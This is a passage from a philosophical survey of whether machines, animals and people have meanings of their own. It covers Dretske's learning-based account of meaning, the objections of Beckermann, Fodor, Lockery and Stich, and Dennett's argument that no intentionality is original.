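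Dretske's verdict can be partly defended. The trainers cared about marijuana and gave rewards only when it was present, but the dog cared only that wagging its tail at this smell earned it a biscuit, and it would have learned to find oregano just as readily. So perhaps the training gave the dog a state about biscuits, or about a smell, and no thought about marijuana. But the dog would still be a thinker of some kind. This also isn't the reason Dretske gives. He accepts that the dog's state has the content that marijuana is present and denies only that the content explains anything.

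Lockery and Stich (1989) drew the opposite conclusion about animals from his work. In *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, they held that Dretske's analysis suggests that mental representation is involved in both classical conditioning, where an animal learns that one event goes with another, and operant conditioning, where rewards make an action more frequent. They thought the analysis fitted the known physiology of conditioning well but missed some necessary features of human mental representation.

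In the passages of the address that Beckermann, Hauser and Dietrich quote, Dretske talks about machines, robots and computers in general, without separating machines that learn from machines that follow a fixed program. The dog, which is sometimes the only part of the argument that people remember, is therefore not clearly a verdict on machines that learn. In the doorbell argument, he mentions nothing that only a living thing could have. Suppose a household robot adjusts its weights because a certain sound has regularly accompanied visitors, and now rolls to the door when it hears the sound. If exposure to a correlation is what lets meaning explain the woman's behavior, it should do the same for the robot's. Dretske had held since the early 1980s that beliefs get their contents through learning, but his full account of how learning lets those contents explain behavior belongs to his later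 work.

### Beckermann's objection

Beckermann turns Dretske's claim into a definition. A system is a semantic system, one that understands meaning, if and only if at least some of its behavior is due to the meaning of its symbols or inner states and not just to the symbols or states themselves. He then argues that no system, including a person, satisfies this definition.

Causes work through their properties and relations. A match sets fire to a haystack because it is burning and is close enough to the hay. So if meaning is a cause, there should be true causal statements in which having a certain meaning is one of the relevant properties. Let P(s) say that a symbol s means that p, R(s, A) that the person A perceives s, and H(A) that A performs a certain action. The simplest version of Dretske's claim is then that some statements of this form are true:

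P(s) & R(s, A) → H(A)

Beckermann objects that a causal statement of this kind requires a general law. Suppose p is that something is burning and the action is shouting "Fire!" The law would then be that A shouts "Fire!" whenever A perceives anything that means there is a fire. A would have to recognize every natural sign of fire and know how to say "it's burning" in every language. No such person exists, because people have to learn what signs mean.

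Perhaps, then, the kind of symbol matters as well. If S(s) says that s is a symbol of a certain type, such as the English word "fire", the claim becomes:

S(s) & P(s) & R(s, A) → H(A)

A law of this form could easily be true, because it is enough that A always reacts to that type of symbol in the same way. But Beckermann says that for P to be a cause, it must also be true that A would not have performed the action if the symbol had not had that meaning.

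Beckermann tests this with a dog called Hasso. Hasso's owner has been ringing a bell whenever there is food in the kitchen, and Hasso has learned to run there when he hears it. The owner then decides to ring the bell only when it is raining, so the bell now means rain. The next time it rings, Hasso runs to the kitchen as usual and finds nothing to eat. So it is false that Hasso would have stayed where he was if the bell had not meant food. Beckermann thinks the same is true of people. The woman with the doorbell, for example, will go on answering it for a while after the local children start ringing it and running away.

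Dretske concludes that people and dogs both respond to signs, and that their responses depend on the meaning they attach to a sign rather than the meaning it actually has.

### Whether the past correlation can do the explaining

Dretske could reply that Beckermann has changed the bell's meaning too late. Two claims about Hasso are easy to run together:

- If the bell had not meant food today, Hasso would not have run to the kitchen today.
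- If the bell had not gone with food in the past, Hasso would not have run to the kitchen today.

Beckermann's story shows that the first claim is false but the second is true, at least if Hasso had no other reason to go. The doorbell argument depends only on the second claim, because exposure to a correlation takes time. If the owner had rung the bell for rain from the beginning, Hasso would never have learned to run to the kitchen when he heard it.

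I think this reply succeeds, but Dretske has to give up the idea that a sign's current meaning produces the movement. He had suggested this when he wrote that in his own case a movement is produced "by the meaning of an occurent sign". When Hasso's bell first rings for rain, the meaning of the earlier rings explains his behavior, and the bell's current meaning has no effect. This also helps Dretske, because if Hasso's training determines what his inner state is about, the state can still be about food after the owner changes the rule, and Hasso can be wrong. But the state no longer indicates food, so its content can't just be what it currently indicates.

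There is also some doubt about whether the past meaning explains the behavior or whether the accompanying events alone do. If another dog hears a neighbor's bell twenty times and, by pure luck, its dinner is ready each time, it will run to its bowl just as Hasso does. Yet the neighbor's bell never indicated dinner, because it would have rung even if dinner had not been ready. The series of pairings changes a dog's brain, whether or not there is a reliable connection behind it.

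Still, in Hasso's case there was a reliable connection, and it explains why the pairings occurred. A gambler who sees a loaded die come up six twenty times might start betting on six. A fair die could have produced the same rolls, but it is natural to say that the gambler bets on six partly because the die is loaded. Similarly, Hasso runs partly because the bell used to mean food. This explanation is less direct than Dretske's talk of meaning moving a finger suggests.

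The reply creates a bigger problem for the distinction Dretske wanted to draw. An engineer puts a metal strip into a thermostat because the strip bends with the temperature, so a past correlation also explains why the strip is wired to switch the heater on and off. To exclude thermostats, Dretske has to add that the correlation must work through the system's own exposure to it, and not just through what an engineer knows. This addition is reasonable and fits what he says about the doorbell. But the police dog had its own exposure, as does a robot that learns which sound goes with visitors. Dretske can therefore defend the claim that meaning explains behavior, but only by accepting that some dogs or machines fall on the same side of his distinction as people.

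### What a machine would have to learn

Beckermann considers another suggestion for separating people from animals, that people connect a sign with a meaning while a dog connects it only with a fixed response. He argues that Hasso's behavior is too varied for this. If Hasso is already in the kitchen when the bell rings, he may only turn around. If the door is shut, he may jump out of the window and come back in through the garden door. If there is no way in, he may scratch at the door or whine in front of his owner, and if he isn't hungry he may not move at all. No single movement is common to all these cases. It makes more sense to say that Hasso has learned to associate the bell with the fact that there is a full bowl in the kitchen, and then acts in whatever way suits that fact and his appetite.

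So Beckermann redefines a semantic system as one that can associate a symbol with the state of affairs it means. As a rule, a system does this if it comes to believe that the state of affairs obtains whenever it perceives the symbol. This assumes that Hasso has beliefs, which Donald Davidson, for instance, denied of any creature without language. Beckermann replies that we can work out what an animal believes from both the causes and the effects of its beliefs. A belief must influence behavior in a suitable way, and perception must normally produce it when, and only when, the believed state of affairs obtains.

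On this view, a machine that understands a sign needs a perceptual apparatus that normally puts it into some state Z when and only when a certain state of affairs obtains, such as there being a full bowl in the kitchen. It must also be able to learn to go into Z when it perceives the sign, even if it can't see the bowl. Beckermann sees no difficulty in principle with either requirement. He thinks that understanding sentences mainly requires the further ability to analyze their structure, and that AI programs of the 1980s had already shown that machines can do this. Rapaport's *Syntactic semantics* (1988) made the stronger claim, against both Searle and Dretske, that the semantics a computer needs for understanding language is itself just a kind of symbol manipulation.

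Beckermann's recipe describes a genuine kind of learning, and it gives a better account than the 1985 address of how Hasso can be mistaken about the bell. But what the machine learns is only which sign goes with Z. Z has to be about a full bowl already. Beckermann says it is, because it normally occurs just when there is one. But the coin state in the drink machine that went to Panama also had a normal cause, and its meaning still depended on its owners' purposes. (Beckermann does say in a footnote that beliefs need more than perceptual mechanisms, including some way of updating them.)

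Beckermann also acknowledges a gap in his reply. Dretske's claim covers inner states as well as outer signs such as bells and words, but Beckermann's definition covers only outer signs. He believes his causal objection applies to beliefs too, but responding to the meaning of a belief can't consist in forming a second belief with the same content, because that would be circular. He defers the question of what it does consist in.

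## 1986–1998: Dretske's account of how learning gives a state its own meaning

Beckermann left open how the meaning of an inner state could affect what a creature does. Dretske offered an answer in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). As Lockery and Stich present it, the book starts from a conflict between two explanations of an ordinary action. Fred goes to the kitchen because he wants a drink and thinks there is beer in the fridge. But his legs move because nerve impulses make his muscles contract, and biologists may one day describe every step without mentioning beer. Dretske wanted to keep both explanations and argued that they answer different questions.

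### How an indicator gets its job

If someone lifts a rat's paw, the paw moves but the rat has not done anything. Dretske therefore distinguishes movement from behavior, which is a process in which a state inside the animal (C) causes a movement (M). We can ask what triggered the process on a particular occasion, and also why, in this animal, C causes M rather than some other movement or none.

Lockery and Stich illustrate the difference with a friend's garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the door's motor. In Dretske's terms, the heat is the triggering cause. It doesn't explain why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace. Perhaps the friend found that opening the door cools the house, or wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or did the wiring as a joke. Whatever explains the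 wiring is the structuring cause. In a later paper, *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske gives the example of a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

Dretske's main example in animals is operant conditioning. A rat is in a box where pressing a lever produces food only when a light is on. From the start, some state C in the rat's brain occurs when the light is on, so C indicates that condition, which Dretske calls F. At first C has no effect on the rat's movements. The rat then happens to press the lever while the light is on and gets food, and after enough repetitions, C makes it press. Other states in the rat's brain indicate other things, such as the hum of a fan, but they do not correlate with the food and gain no control over the rat's movements. Dretske uses "recruitment"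 for this process, in which C gains control because of what it indicates.

The engineer who puts a metal strip in a thermostat does something similar, but has to know what the strip indicates. Nobody has to know what C indicates, and the experimenter who decides when food arrives may not know that C exists.

Recruitment gives C the function of indicating F. Dretske holds that C gets "a genuine meaning" as soon as its connection with F helps to explain what the animal does. From then on, C can be wrong. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, gives the example of his cat Zoey, who learned as a kitten to come running at the sound of food falling into her dish. If the rattle of marbles triggers the same state, the state misrepresents the marbles as food. In a kitten that had learned nothing about the sound, the state would have no such function, so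 it could not misrepresent the marbles.

Dretske calls such states beliefs, or at least proto-beliefs, borrowing F. P. Ramsey's idea that a belief is a map "by means of which we steer". According to Lockery and Stich, the only major difference he saw between an animal's proto-belief and his own belief about the beer was that people have many more beliefs, in a much richer network. In 1985, by contrast, he had grouped the police dog with the machines, although its trainers had also used rewards.

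In "Minds, Machines, and Money" (1998), Dretske returns to the worry he had earlier illustrated with the engraved key, that a belief's content plays no part in causing behavior. He compares the content to a coin's value, since a vending machine responds only to the coin's size and shape. The distinction between triggering and structuring causes suggests a reply. A coin's value triggers nothing inside the machine, but it explains why people build machines that respond to discs of that size and shape. Similarly, the fact that C indicates the light doesn't trigger the movement of the rat's paw, but it explains why C triggers that movement.

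The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker objected that the account is circular. C is supposed to cause M because of what C means, yet C acquires its meaning only by coming to cause M. One could reply that C indicated the light all along, and that this explains the recruitment. But an indicator can't be wrong, as a belief can, so the explanation would rely on something less than the content of a belief. Richardson thinks Baker is right and Dretske's reply fails, and he proposes separating the mechanisms that give states their meaning from the ones that use that meaning. A creature could then learn what a sign means well before acting on it, as the woman with the doorbell apparently did.

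### Three devices with the same weight

The small robot in this invented example is much simpler than any animal. It operates in a room with a lamp and a panel. Pushing the panel recharges the robot's battery, but only while the lamp is lit. Lamplight turns on a sensor, and a number called the sensor's weight determines how strongly the sensor drives the robot's arm. When the sensor is on, the arm pushes the panel if the weight is above 0.8. The arm also pushes the panel at random from time to time.

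The weight starts at 0. Each time a push recharges the battery while the sensor is on, the weight moves half the remaining distance to 1, so it is 0.5 after the first such push, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third. From then on, the robot pushes the panel whenever the lamp comes on.

This trained robot fits Dretske's description well. If the sensor had responded only to darkness, it would have been off whenever the battery charged, and its weight would still be 0. So the sensor drives the arm because it indicates the lit lamp. Suppose someone now shines a flashlight at the sensor while the lamp is off. The arm pushes and the battery doesn't charge. On Dretske's account, the sensor's state misrepresents the lamp as lit. The same flashlight on the first day would have produced the same sensor state but no misrepresentation.

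However, a weight of 0.875 does not prove that recruitment took place. A broken sensor that is always on would reach 0.875 just as quickly. A sensor that flickers at random and is on half the time has a one-in-eight chance of being on for all of the first three recharges. Neither sensor indicates anything, so indication cannot explain why its weight rises.

It is also unclear when the meaning begins. After two rewards, the lamp's connection with the battery has changed the weight, but the sensor still can't move the arm. Dretske ties meaning to control over movement, so presumably the state has no content until the third reward. If the robot's designer had chosen a threshold of 0.7, the state would have had content one reward sooner.

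An engineer could build a physically identical robot by setting the weight to 0.875, knowing that the sensor responds to lamps. This preset robot would behave like the trained one, and the flashlight would fool it too. But its sensor would drive its arm because of what the engineer knew and wanted. Its state would therefore have the function of indicating the lamp only in the same way that a thermostat's strip has the function of indicating the temperature. If the engineer had typed the number by accident, the state would have no function, although the robot would still recharge itself just as well.

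Lockery and Stich have serious doubts about Dretske's account of belief, but they praise its appeal to history. They point out that a complete description of the nerve circuits would not explain why one rat presses the lever when the light comes on and its identical twin does not. The two robots are a harder case, because they do the same things. History explains how each came to behave as it does, but no test of their present behavior would reveal which one had learned.

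The preset robot may not stay like a thermostat for long. Its learning rule still works, so its next recharge moves the weight to 0.9375. If weights also faded over time, then after a month the robot would still push the panel only because recharging had kept the weight above 0.8. The robot would have started pushing because of what the engineer knew, but the lamp's connection with the battery would explain why it still does. That looks like recruitment, although the robot never had to learn the behavior.

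Finally, suppose a third robot has the same parts as the others, and a backup program copies the 0.875 weight to it from the trained robot. Nobody involved needs to know what the number does. The explanation of the copied weight goes back to the lamp and the battery in the trained robot's room without passing through anyone's beliefs about lamps, and in this respect the copy is unlike a thermostat. But the copy's own sensor played no part in that history and has never detected a lamp.

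The theory doesn't settle whether the copied state has a meaning of its own. It does if it is enough that a past correlation between that kind of sensor and lamps explains the wiring. If the system must have experienced the correlation itself, the copied state lacks such a meaning, at least until the copy has recharged a few times. Dretske has a reason to require the system's own experience, because it is hard to exclude the thermostat otherwise. But he could instead rule out only those histories in which the wiring depends on what somebody knows or wants, which would exclude the thermostat and the preset robot but not the copy.

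Dretske never defined "function", and the definitions other philosophers have proposed disagree about cases such as copied weights and identical robots. Richardson surveys several. On Ruth Millikan's definition, a heart has the function of pumping because it belongs to a type that has survived by pumping, so even a heart that can't pump inherits the function. A copied weight might inherit its function in the same way. Richardson prefers a definition based on what a trait contributes now. Some biologists believe that feathers first served as insulation, and he thinks it would be odd to deny that the feathers of the first bird to fly with them had the function of making flight possible. On a definition like his, three identical robots in identical rooms should have states with the same function. Learning would be a good way to produce such a state, but the state's meaning would not depend on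 its having been learned.

### Recipes for a mind

In *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works* (1994), Dretske argues that to understand the mind we need a recipe for making one. We could have the recipe and still be unable to follow it, because the materials might be too expensive or the work illegal. Following instructions isn't enough for understanding. Dretske's son, for example, once assembled a television from a kit and learned almost nothing about how televisions work. The recipe must start from parts we already understand, and these can't already have the feature we want to explain, just as a cake recipe can't list a small cake among its ingredients.

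Dretske concludes that a recipe for thought can't include anyone's interpretations, since that would be "like making candy out of candy". By this standard, the preset robot may work well as a robot, but it can't help us understand meaning, because its recipe includes an engineer who already has thoughts about lamps.

*Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi that quotes the essay at length, presents it as a response to Searle. Unlike other critics, who tried to find some understanding in the Chinese Room, Dretske grants that shuffling symbols produces none and asks what else a builder would have to add. The notes give this as a reason for his popularity among roboticists.

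Dretske adds that some recipes work only if the right person follows them. A $100 bill or a Rembrandt made in somebody's basement is not genuine, however good it looks, because the wrong person made it. The comparison supports his view that the states of two physically identical robots can differ in meaning because the robots have different histories. But it doesn't settle whether a copy of a robot has states with the same meaning as the original's. A perfect copy of a Rembrandt is not a Rembrandt, but $100 bills are all copies of one design and are genuine if they come from the right press.

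Dretske's *Can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) had addressed machines more directly. According to a reader's notes on the paper, *Intelligence as a measure of information conversation ratio*, he says philosophers tend to think of intelligence as like money, which everyone has, though some have more than others, while computer scientists think of it as like wealth, which belongs only to people with more money than average. The notes also say he held that thoughts must also do something, and sometimes explain what the thinker does. On this view, an action that thought doesn't explain is not intelligent, so the preset robot's first push is useful but not intelligent, however well timed it is.

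*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply published in the same journal, attributes to Dretske the assumption that a state can govern behavior through its content only if the system acquired the state by interacting with its environment. The reply distinguishes acquiring a state that represents something from having a state that comes to represent something. Builders could load a machine with states "destined" to gain predictable meanings once it starts work. This describes the preset robot after a month well, and it seems to be a change Dretske could accept. The reply presents it as making his approach consistent with a more modest version of AI's original ambitions. The machine would still have to interact with the world for its states to gain meaning, but it wouldn't have to start from nothing.

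### When training ends

Learning was already central to Dretske's theory in 1981, though it played a different role. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) describes teaching a child what a bird is. The teacher shows the child birds and other things, with some kind of feedback, until something in the child's head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. Dretske says that how this happens is, as far as he is concerned, a miracle. If the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", the airplane has activated a structure that developed to carry information about birds, so the child falsely believes that the airplane is a bird. Dretske compares the structure to blue ink on a map, which means water even where the mapmaker has made a mistake, because that is the information it is there to carry.

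Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, called this use of a learning period "ingenious but hopeless". He complained that there is no principled point at which training ends and ordinary use of a symbol begins. He also pointed out that if only learned symbols can misrepresent, innate information can never be false. His main objection concerned what would have happened if an airplane had flown over while the child was still learning. The child now says "bird" at the sight of an airplane, so presumably the child would have said it then too. The lessons therefore connected the child's state with birds or airplanes. By Dretske's own principles, the state then means "bird or airplane", so calling the airplane a "bird" is not a mistake.

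Dretske could not easily dismiss airplanes that never actually flew over. Fodor reports that Dretske himself relied on unrealized possibilities when he discussed a planet with two watery liquids, H₂O and XYZ. Dretske held that someone who learned the concept of water from XYZ alone would still have a concept that covers both liquids, because H₂O would have produced the same response.

Fodor offers a reply on Dretske's behalf, that the teacher would have corrected the child if an airplane had flown over. He rejects it because it makes the content of the child's state depend on what the teacher intends, and the theory was supposed to explain intentionality without presupposing any.

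Dretske's 1988 account has a better answer. If someone had shone a flashlight at the robot's sensor during training and the arm had pushed, the battery would not have charged and the connection's weight would not have risen. This difference between the lamp and the flashlight does not depend on anyone intending to correct the robot. The account also does not need to identify when the learning period ends. The weight keeps rising after the robot starts to act, to 0.9375 and then to about 0.969, and never reaches 1, but at every stage rewards strengthen the connection only when the lamp is lit.

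With recruitment, the theory therefore no longer depends on a teacher. This does not entirely solve Fodor's problem, because the sensor has to indicate the lamp before anything can recruit it for that reason. If a flashlight could easily have set the sensor off during training, perhaps it indicated only that some light was shining on it.

Fodor agreed that functions could help, provided they are natural ones that don't depend on anyone's intentions. But he warned that on such a theory a belief must be true whenever the mechanism that produced it is functioning normally. This isn't a problem for Dretske if "functioning normally" means doing its job, because a mechanism can be in perfect order and still fail to do its job. The robot's sensor can fail this way when someone shines a flashlight at it, just as a healthy sperm can fail to reach an egg.

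### Bacteria, cows and a changing list of signs

In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske considered a creature that can't learn. Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that align them with the earth's magnetic field. In northern waters this leads them down, away from oxygen-rich surface water that would kill them. If someone holds a magnet nearby, they swim up and die. Perhaps the magnetosome's function is just to indicate the direction of the field around it. If so, it did that correctly even near the magnet, and it didn't misrepresent where the safe water was.

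Dretske's answer, as Richardson explains it, is that a creature needs more than one way of detecting the same thing. Suppose a bacterium also had a light sensor and swam away from light, which is brighter near the surface. Either the magnetic field or the light could then cause the same inner state. Neither is necessary for the state, so its function must be to indicate the dangerous water, which both are signs of.

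But a critic can say that the state indicates "magnetic field or bright light" and is still never wrong. Dretske replies by appealing to learning. As an animal learns by association to recognize new signs of the same danger, the list of things that set off its inner state grows. If the state meant "one of the things on the list", its meaning would change with every addition. Yet we ordinarily think that what a state represents stays the same over time. A person who has learned to apply "cow" to cows still means cows by it after learning to recognize them by their bells. So the state must represent the danger itself, or the cow, and not the list.

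Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, concludes that combining learning with an unchanging meaning does not secure what Dretske needed, which was for the laws of nature to allow a state to occur when what it means is not so. One reason to share Slater's doubt is that a single unchanging description can cover the changing list of signs. For example, the state might mean "something that has gone with danger in my experience", which will be true whenever the state occurs, however many signs the animal adds. This is a strange thing for an animal to think, but it does not change over time, so Dretske's argument does not exclude it.

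Concepts can also change. In the 1983 précis, Dretske himself says that a child's concept of water may be refined over time until it is closer to an adult's. If so, a change in what a state responds to sometimes changes its content, and the theory needs some way to tell when. The recruitment account offers one. The animal learned to avoid the signs because of the danger that came with them, so the danger explains the learning. But then the explanation determines the content, and the theory no longer relies on the claim that meanings stay the same.

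### Slugs and butterflies

Dretske accepted that his theory could conflict with psychology, and Slater quotes his 1981 remark that he was prepared to see parts of it "condemned as factually inadequate". Lockery and Stich checked the later version against what biologists knew about learning and found that it fit well. Their main evidence came from *Aplysia*, a sea slug that withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Nerve cells that respond to touch on different parts of the siphon connect directly to the cells that move the gill. In experiments, researchers paired the activity of one touch cell with a shock to the slug's tail. Afterward, that cell produced a stronger withdrawal, but a touch cell not paired with the shock did not.

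The slug has states that indicate touch, and the one paired with the shock gains more control over the movement. This is classical conditioning, in which the shock comes whatever the slug does, whereas the rat gets food only if it presses. Lockery and Stich argue that this difference doesn't matter for Dretske's account, because in both cases what a state indicates explains why that state, and not another, gains control. They also note that learning in the slug strengthens existing connections rather than creating new ones, so a robot whose weight started at 0.1 would be more lifelike. This doesn't matter either, as long as what the state indicates explains which connection gets stronger.

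Lockery and Stich doubt that recruitment can produce content as specific as that of human beliefs. Fred believes that there is beer in the fridge, not that there is ale or stout. Oedipus believed that Jocasta would be a good person to marry, but not that his mother would be, although they were the same woman. Lockery and Stich argue from one of Dretske's own examples.

Monarch butterflies taste foul because they store a poison from the milkweed they eat. Viceroy butterflies look much the same but are harmless. A bird eats several foul-tasting monarchs and from then on avoids anything that looks like one. It has also eaten a few viceroys, and one monarch that contained no poison, without ill effects. Some state C in the bird now makes it avoid these butterflies. C might represent poisonous monarchs, all monarchs, or both monarchs and viceroys.

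Dretske's rule is that an internal state C represents only the condition that explains why C came to cause a movement M. The bird learned from poisonous monarchs, so Lockery and Stich conclude that on his rule C must represent poisonous monarchs, which they think can't be right. If a rat only sometimes gets food when it presses a lever with the light on, the same rule implies that its state represents only the flashes that bring food. Yet nothing in the rat distinguishes those flashes from the others, and it seems obvious that the rat has learned about the light. If C instead represents everything that sets it off, the bird's state also represents viceroys, so it is never wrong.

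The rule gives a more natural result for the bird than for the rat. Most people would say that a bird that avoids a viceroy has mistaken it for something nasty. It is much odder to say that the rat is wrong about the light every time the food fails to arrive.

In 1983 Dretske had used a different test. Every sample of water a child sees contains oxygen, so he had to explain why the child learns the concept of water and not that of oxygen. He answered that we can show the child rust, which contains oxygen but is not water. If the child doesn't call it "water", the child is not responding to oxygen. The bird does respond to a viceroy, so by this test its state seems to be about a certain wing pattern. The 1983 test determines content by what the learner responds to, while the 1988 rule determines it by what made the response worth learning. They agree in easy cases but give different contents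 for the bird, and avoiding a viceroy is a mistake only under the 1988 rule.

Dretske needs both tests to give the same answer, because a state has to indicate a condition before learning can recruit it for indicating that condition. If viceroys also trigger C, it is doubtful that C ever indicated monarchs. Lockery and Stich allow a strong correlation to count as indication, but then someone has to decide how strong it must be.

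Stich pressed this point in 1990 by imagining a region where the butterfly population changes steadily from all monarchs in the east to all viceroys in the west. As a bird flies west, its chance of mistaking a viceroy for a monarch rises from zero. Richardson retells the puzzle with 100,000 butterflies at every longitude and asks whether C stops indicating monarchs when the chance of a mistake is one in 90,000, one in 8,500 or one in 50, but any such cutoff looks arbitrary.

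Dretske replied that only a perfectly reliable state indicates anything, so C indicates monarchs only at the far eastern edge. He had argued in 1983 that if any probability below 1 were enough for one event to carry information about another, information could be lost along a chain of events. Suppose the threshold were 0.9. A phone message might make it 0.91 probable that a letter had arrived, and the letter might make it 0.91 probable that someone was ill. Each step would meet the threshold, but the message could make it only about 0.83 probable that the person was ill, which is too low to carry that information.

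Richardson objects that nothing is perfectly reliable, since a strong wind could always blow a viceroy to the eastern edge. If Dretske means only that the chance of error must be negligible, we still have to ask how small a chance counts as negligible. Dretske admitted he had no principled answer, but said the problem "bedevils many areas of philosophy".

Dretske's earlier defense was that we ignore some possibilities whenever we talk about information. A voltmeter carries information about voltage although its spring could break, just as a refrigerator can be empty although it contains dust. He conceded that there is "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in deciding which possibilities to ignore. This concession may be harmless in a theory of knowledge, but it is more serious in a theory of original intentionality. If what a state indicates depends partly on which possibilities people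 choose to ignore, so does what it represents, and its meaning is not fully independent of interpreters.

Dretske could reply that the learner's own surroundings determine which possibilities count. A bird that learned at the eastern edge, where it could meet only monarchs, has a state that indicated monarchs there, and it makes a mistake when it flies west and avoids a viceroy. The trained robot can also be wrong about a flashlight if there were none around while it was learning. This reply explains how both can be wrong after their surroundings change, but it is weaker for a bird that learned in the middle of the region and never left, because that bird could have met viceroys all along.

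## From 1987: Dennett's reply that no intentionality is original

Dretske thought any suggestion that a state's meaning depends partly on the people who describe it threatened his theory. Daniel Dennett thought all meaning depends partly on such people, in brains as well as in machines. He agreed with what critics of thinking machines usually say, that a machine's meanings are derived, but he thought a person's are derived too.

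Dennett called his target the doctrine of original intentionality. An essay on *natural teleology and logic*, which defends the doctrine, quotes his definition of it as the claim that our artifacts may have intentionality derived from us, but ours is "utterly underived". Few beliefs would meet that standard. A child who learned from a teacher that whales are mammals has a belief that came from the teacher's, but it keeps its meaning without anyone interpreting it. An argument against utterly underived meaning may therefore not affect the child's belief.

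### The encyclopedia and the coin detector

Dennett and Haugeland start from a printed encyclopedia, which contains information only because people designed it for their own use. Suppose someone loads its contents into a computer and turns the index into a program that answers typed questions. The computer is still a tool, even if naive users might think they were writing to a person, and its makers gave it its one goal, answering correctly. A chess program seems slightly more independent, since it tries to beat the person playing it and some of its states represent positions on the board, but it is still somebody's toy. Many people conclude from such examples that no machine could ever have meanings of its own. Dennett and Haugeland call this a persuasive theme and not really an argument, which is fair, because a few machines that are plainly tools don't show that every machine must be one.

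Dennett and Haugeland's test case is the drink machine that ends up in Panama. What counts as a mistake by the machine depends on its owners' purposes, but it is less clear when this changes. Suppose the machine has accepted American quarters for ten years, and on its first day in Panama someone puts in a quarter-balboa. The machine may have correctly detected a quarter-balboa, or it may have mistaken the coin for a quarter out of habit. They then imagine giving the machine a memory, a counter that stood at 1,435,792 when it left the United States. If nobody resets the counter, the first Panamanian coin raises it by one, and they ask whether this makes us more inclined to say that the machine is still detecting quarters.

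The machine's memory of the total probably shouldn't matter, because the total has no effect on which coins the machine accepts. Memory might matter more if the machine adjusted its sensor whenever the bank rejected one of its coins. Its past would then help explain what it now accepts, and Dretske would have some reason to say its states were acquiring a meaning of their own.

For Dennett, what the machine's acceptance of a coin means depends on why the machine is in Panama, even though nothing inside it differs from case to case. If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, detecting them is now its function, and accepting the first one is a correct detection, whatever the counter displays. If it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones can mean something once the people in charge notice that the machine is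 useful and start using it to detect quarter-balboas.

Few philosophers would object to this, since the example is only a vending machine. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, explains that he wanted an example so simple that nobody would argue over what to say about it. He then challenged his opponents to show what about more complicated cases brings in different principles.

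Dennett's more complicated case is a man called Jones, who travels to a planet with no horses. It has schmorses, which only a trained biologist with special equipment could tell from horses. When Jones sees one, either he falsely believes that it is a horse, or he truly believes, for the first time, that something is a schmorse. His words don't settle which, because the locals call schmorses "horses". Believers in original intentionality think there must be a fact about which belief he has, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks we should treat Jones as we treated the machine. Jones's history and new surroundings may favor one description, and if they don't, there is no further fact to find. In the entry, Dennett lists Fodor, Searle and Dretske among his opponents, and Millikan, Haugeland and almost everyone in AI among his allies.

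The franchise holder's choice settles what the machine's state means, but nobody has chosen Jones for anything. To apply the same rule to Jones, Dennett needs something else that settles what a person's states mean.

### The robot that guards a sleeper

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, from his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can do so only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for some four hundred years, and the sleeper can't count on descendants to provide them. The capsule could stay at one good site, as a plant does, but conditions there might worsen. It may be safer to put it inside a large robot that can move around, find energy and avoid danger, as animals do.

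The sleeper can't give orders or foresee conditions centuries ahead, so the robot will have to make its own plans. If other people have had the same idea, it will meet robots guarding other sleepers and have to work out when to compete with them and when to form alliances. It will set new goals, some of which may take a century to reach. Another robot might talk it into abandoning its mission. Yet on the view Dennett is attacking, any meaning in the robot is only derived, because its builder made it to keep the sleeper alive.

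Dennett then applies the same reasoning to people. Following the biologist Richard Dawkins, he describes our bodies as survival machines for our genes, which can't themselves act quickly or on information. If the robot's thoughts derive their meaning from the sleeper's purposes, ours derive theirs from our genes. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* (Nanay, 2006) quotes Dennett as writing of the genes, "They are the Unmeant Meaners, and not us". He says that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper, because in both cases the meaning of the items depends on their role in a larger scheme of purposes.

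Dennett still held that people have beliefs. In his view, a thing has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behavior by assuming that it has the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance. By that standard, people and the sleeper's robot both have many beliefs.

The story is a good reply to anyone who says that the robot's thoughts are not its own simply because someone built it for a purpose. But it doesn't show that the robot and the person both lack original meaning. Someone who is sure that people's thoughts are their own, and who accepts the comparison with genes, can conclude that the robot's thoughts are its own too, and that being built for a purpose is no obstacle to original meaning. The part of the argument that bears on machines is that either both have original meaning or neither does.

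In his *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett says he was surprised that philosophers dismissed the comparison as too radical to take seriously. He replied that the biology is uncontested, since bodies are products of a process that tracks, in the first instance, the "interests" of genes. That is true, but genes don't literally have interests, and a body can serve the copying of its genes without the genes meaning anything by it.

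### Why learning should be special

Dretske could accept that design for a purpose is not the issue, because on his account a state gets its own meaning when its owner learns something, and good design is no substitute for that learning. Dennett addressed this view in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*, his chapter in *Dretske and His Critics* (1991), a collection in which Dretske responds to every contributor. The harmony is a match between what a state means and what it makes a creature do, as when an inner sign of danger makes an animal run. Learning, evolution and a competent engineer can all produce this match, and Dennett saw no reason to give learning a special status.

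Dennett (1994), in *The Practical Requirements for Making a Conscious Robot*, describes Cog, a humanoid robot that he and a team at MIT had begun to build. They planned for Cog to spend a long artificial infancy learning from experience, and for a series of improved models to follow it. Much of what the first Cog learned could then be built into the second as innate equipment, so the builders could decide largely by convenience what to install and what to let the robot learn. If a state means something in the first Cog because of how it developed there, it seems odd that an identical state, doing the same job in the second, should mean nothing.

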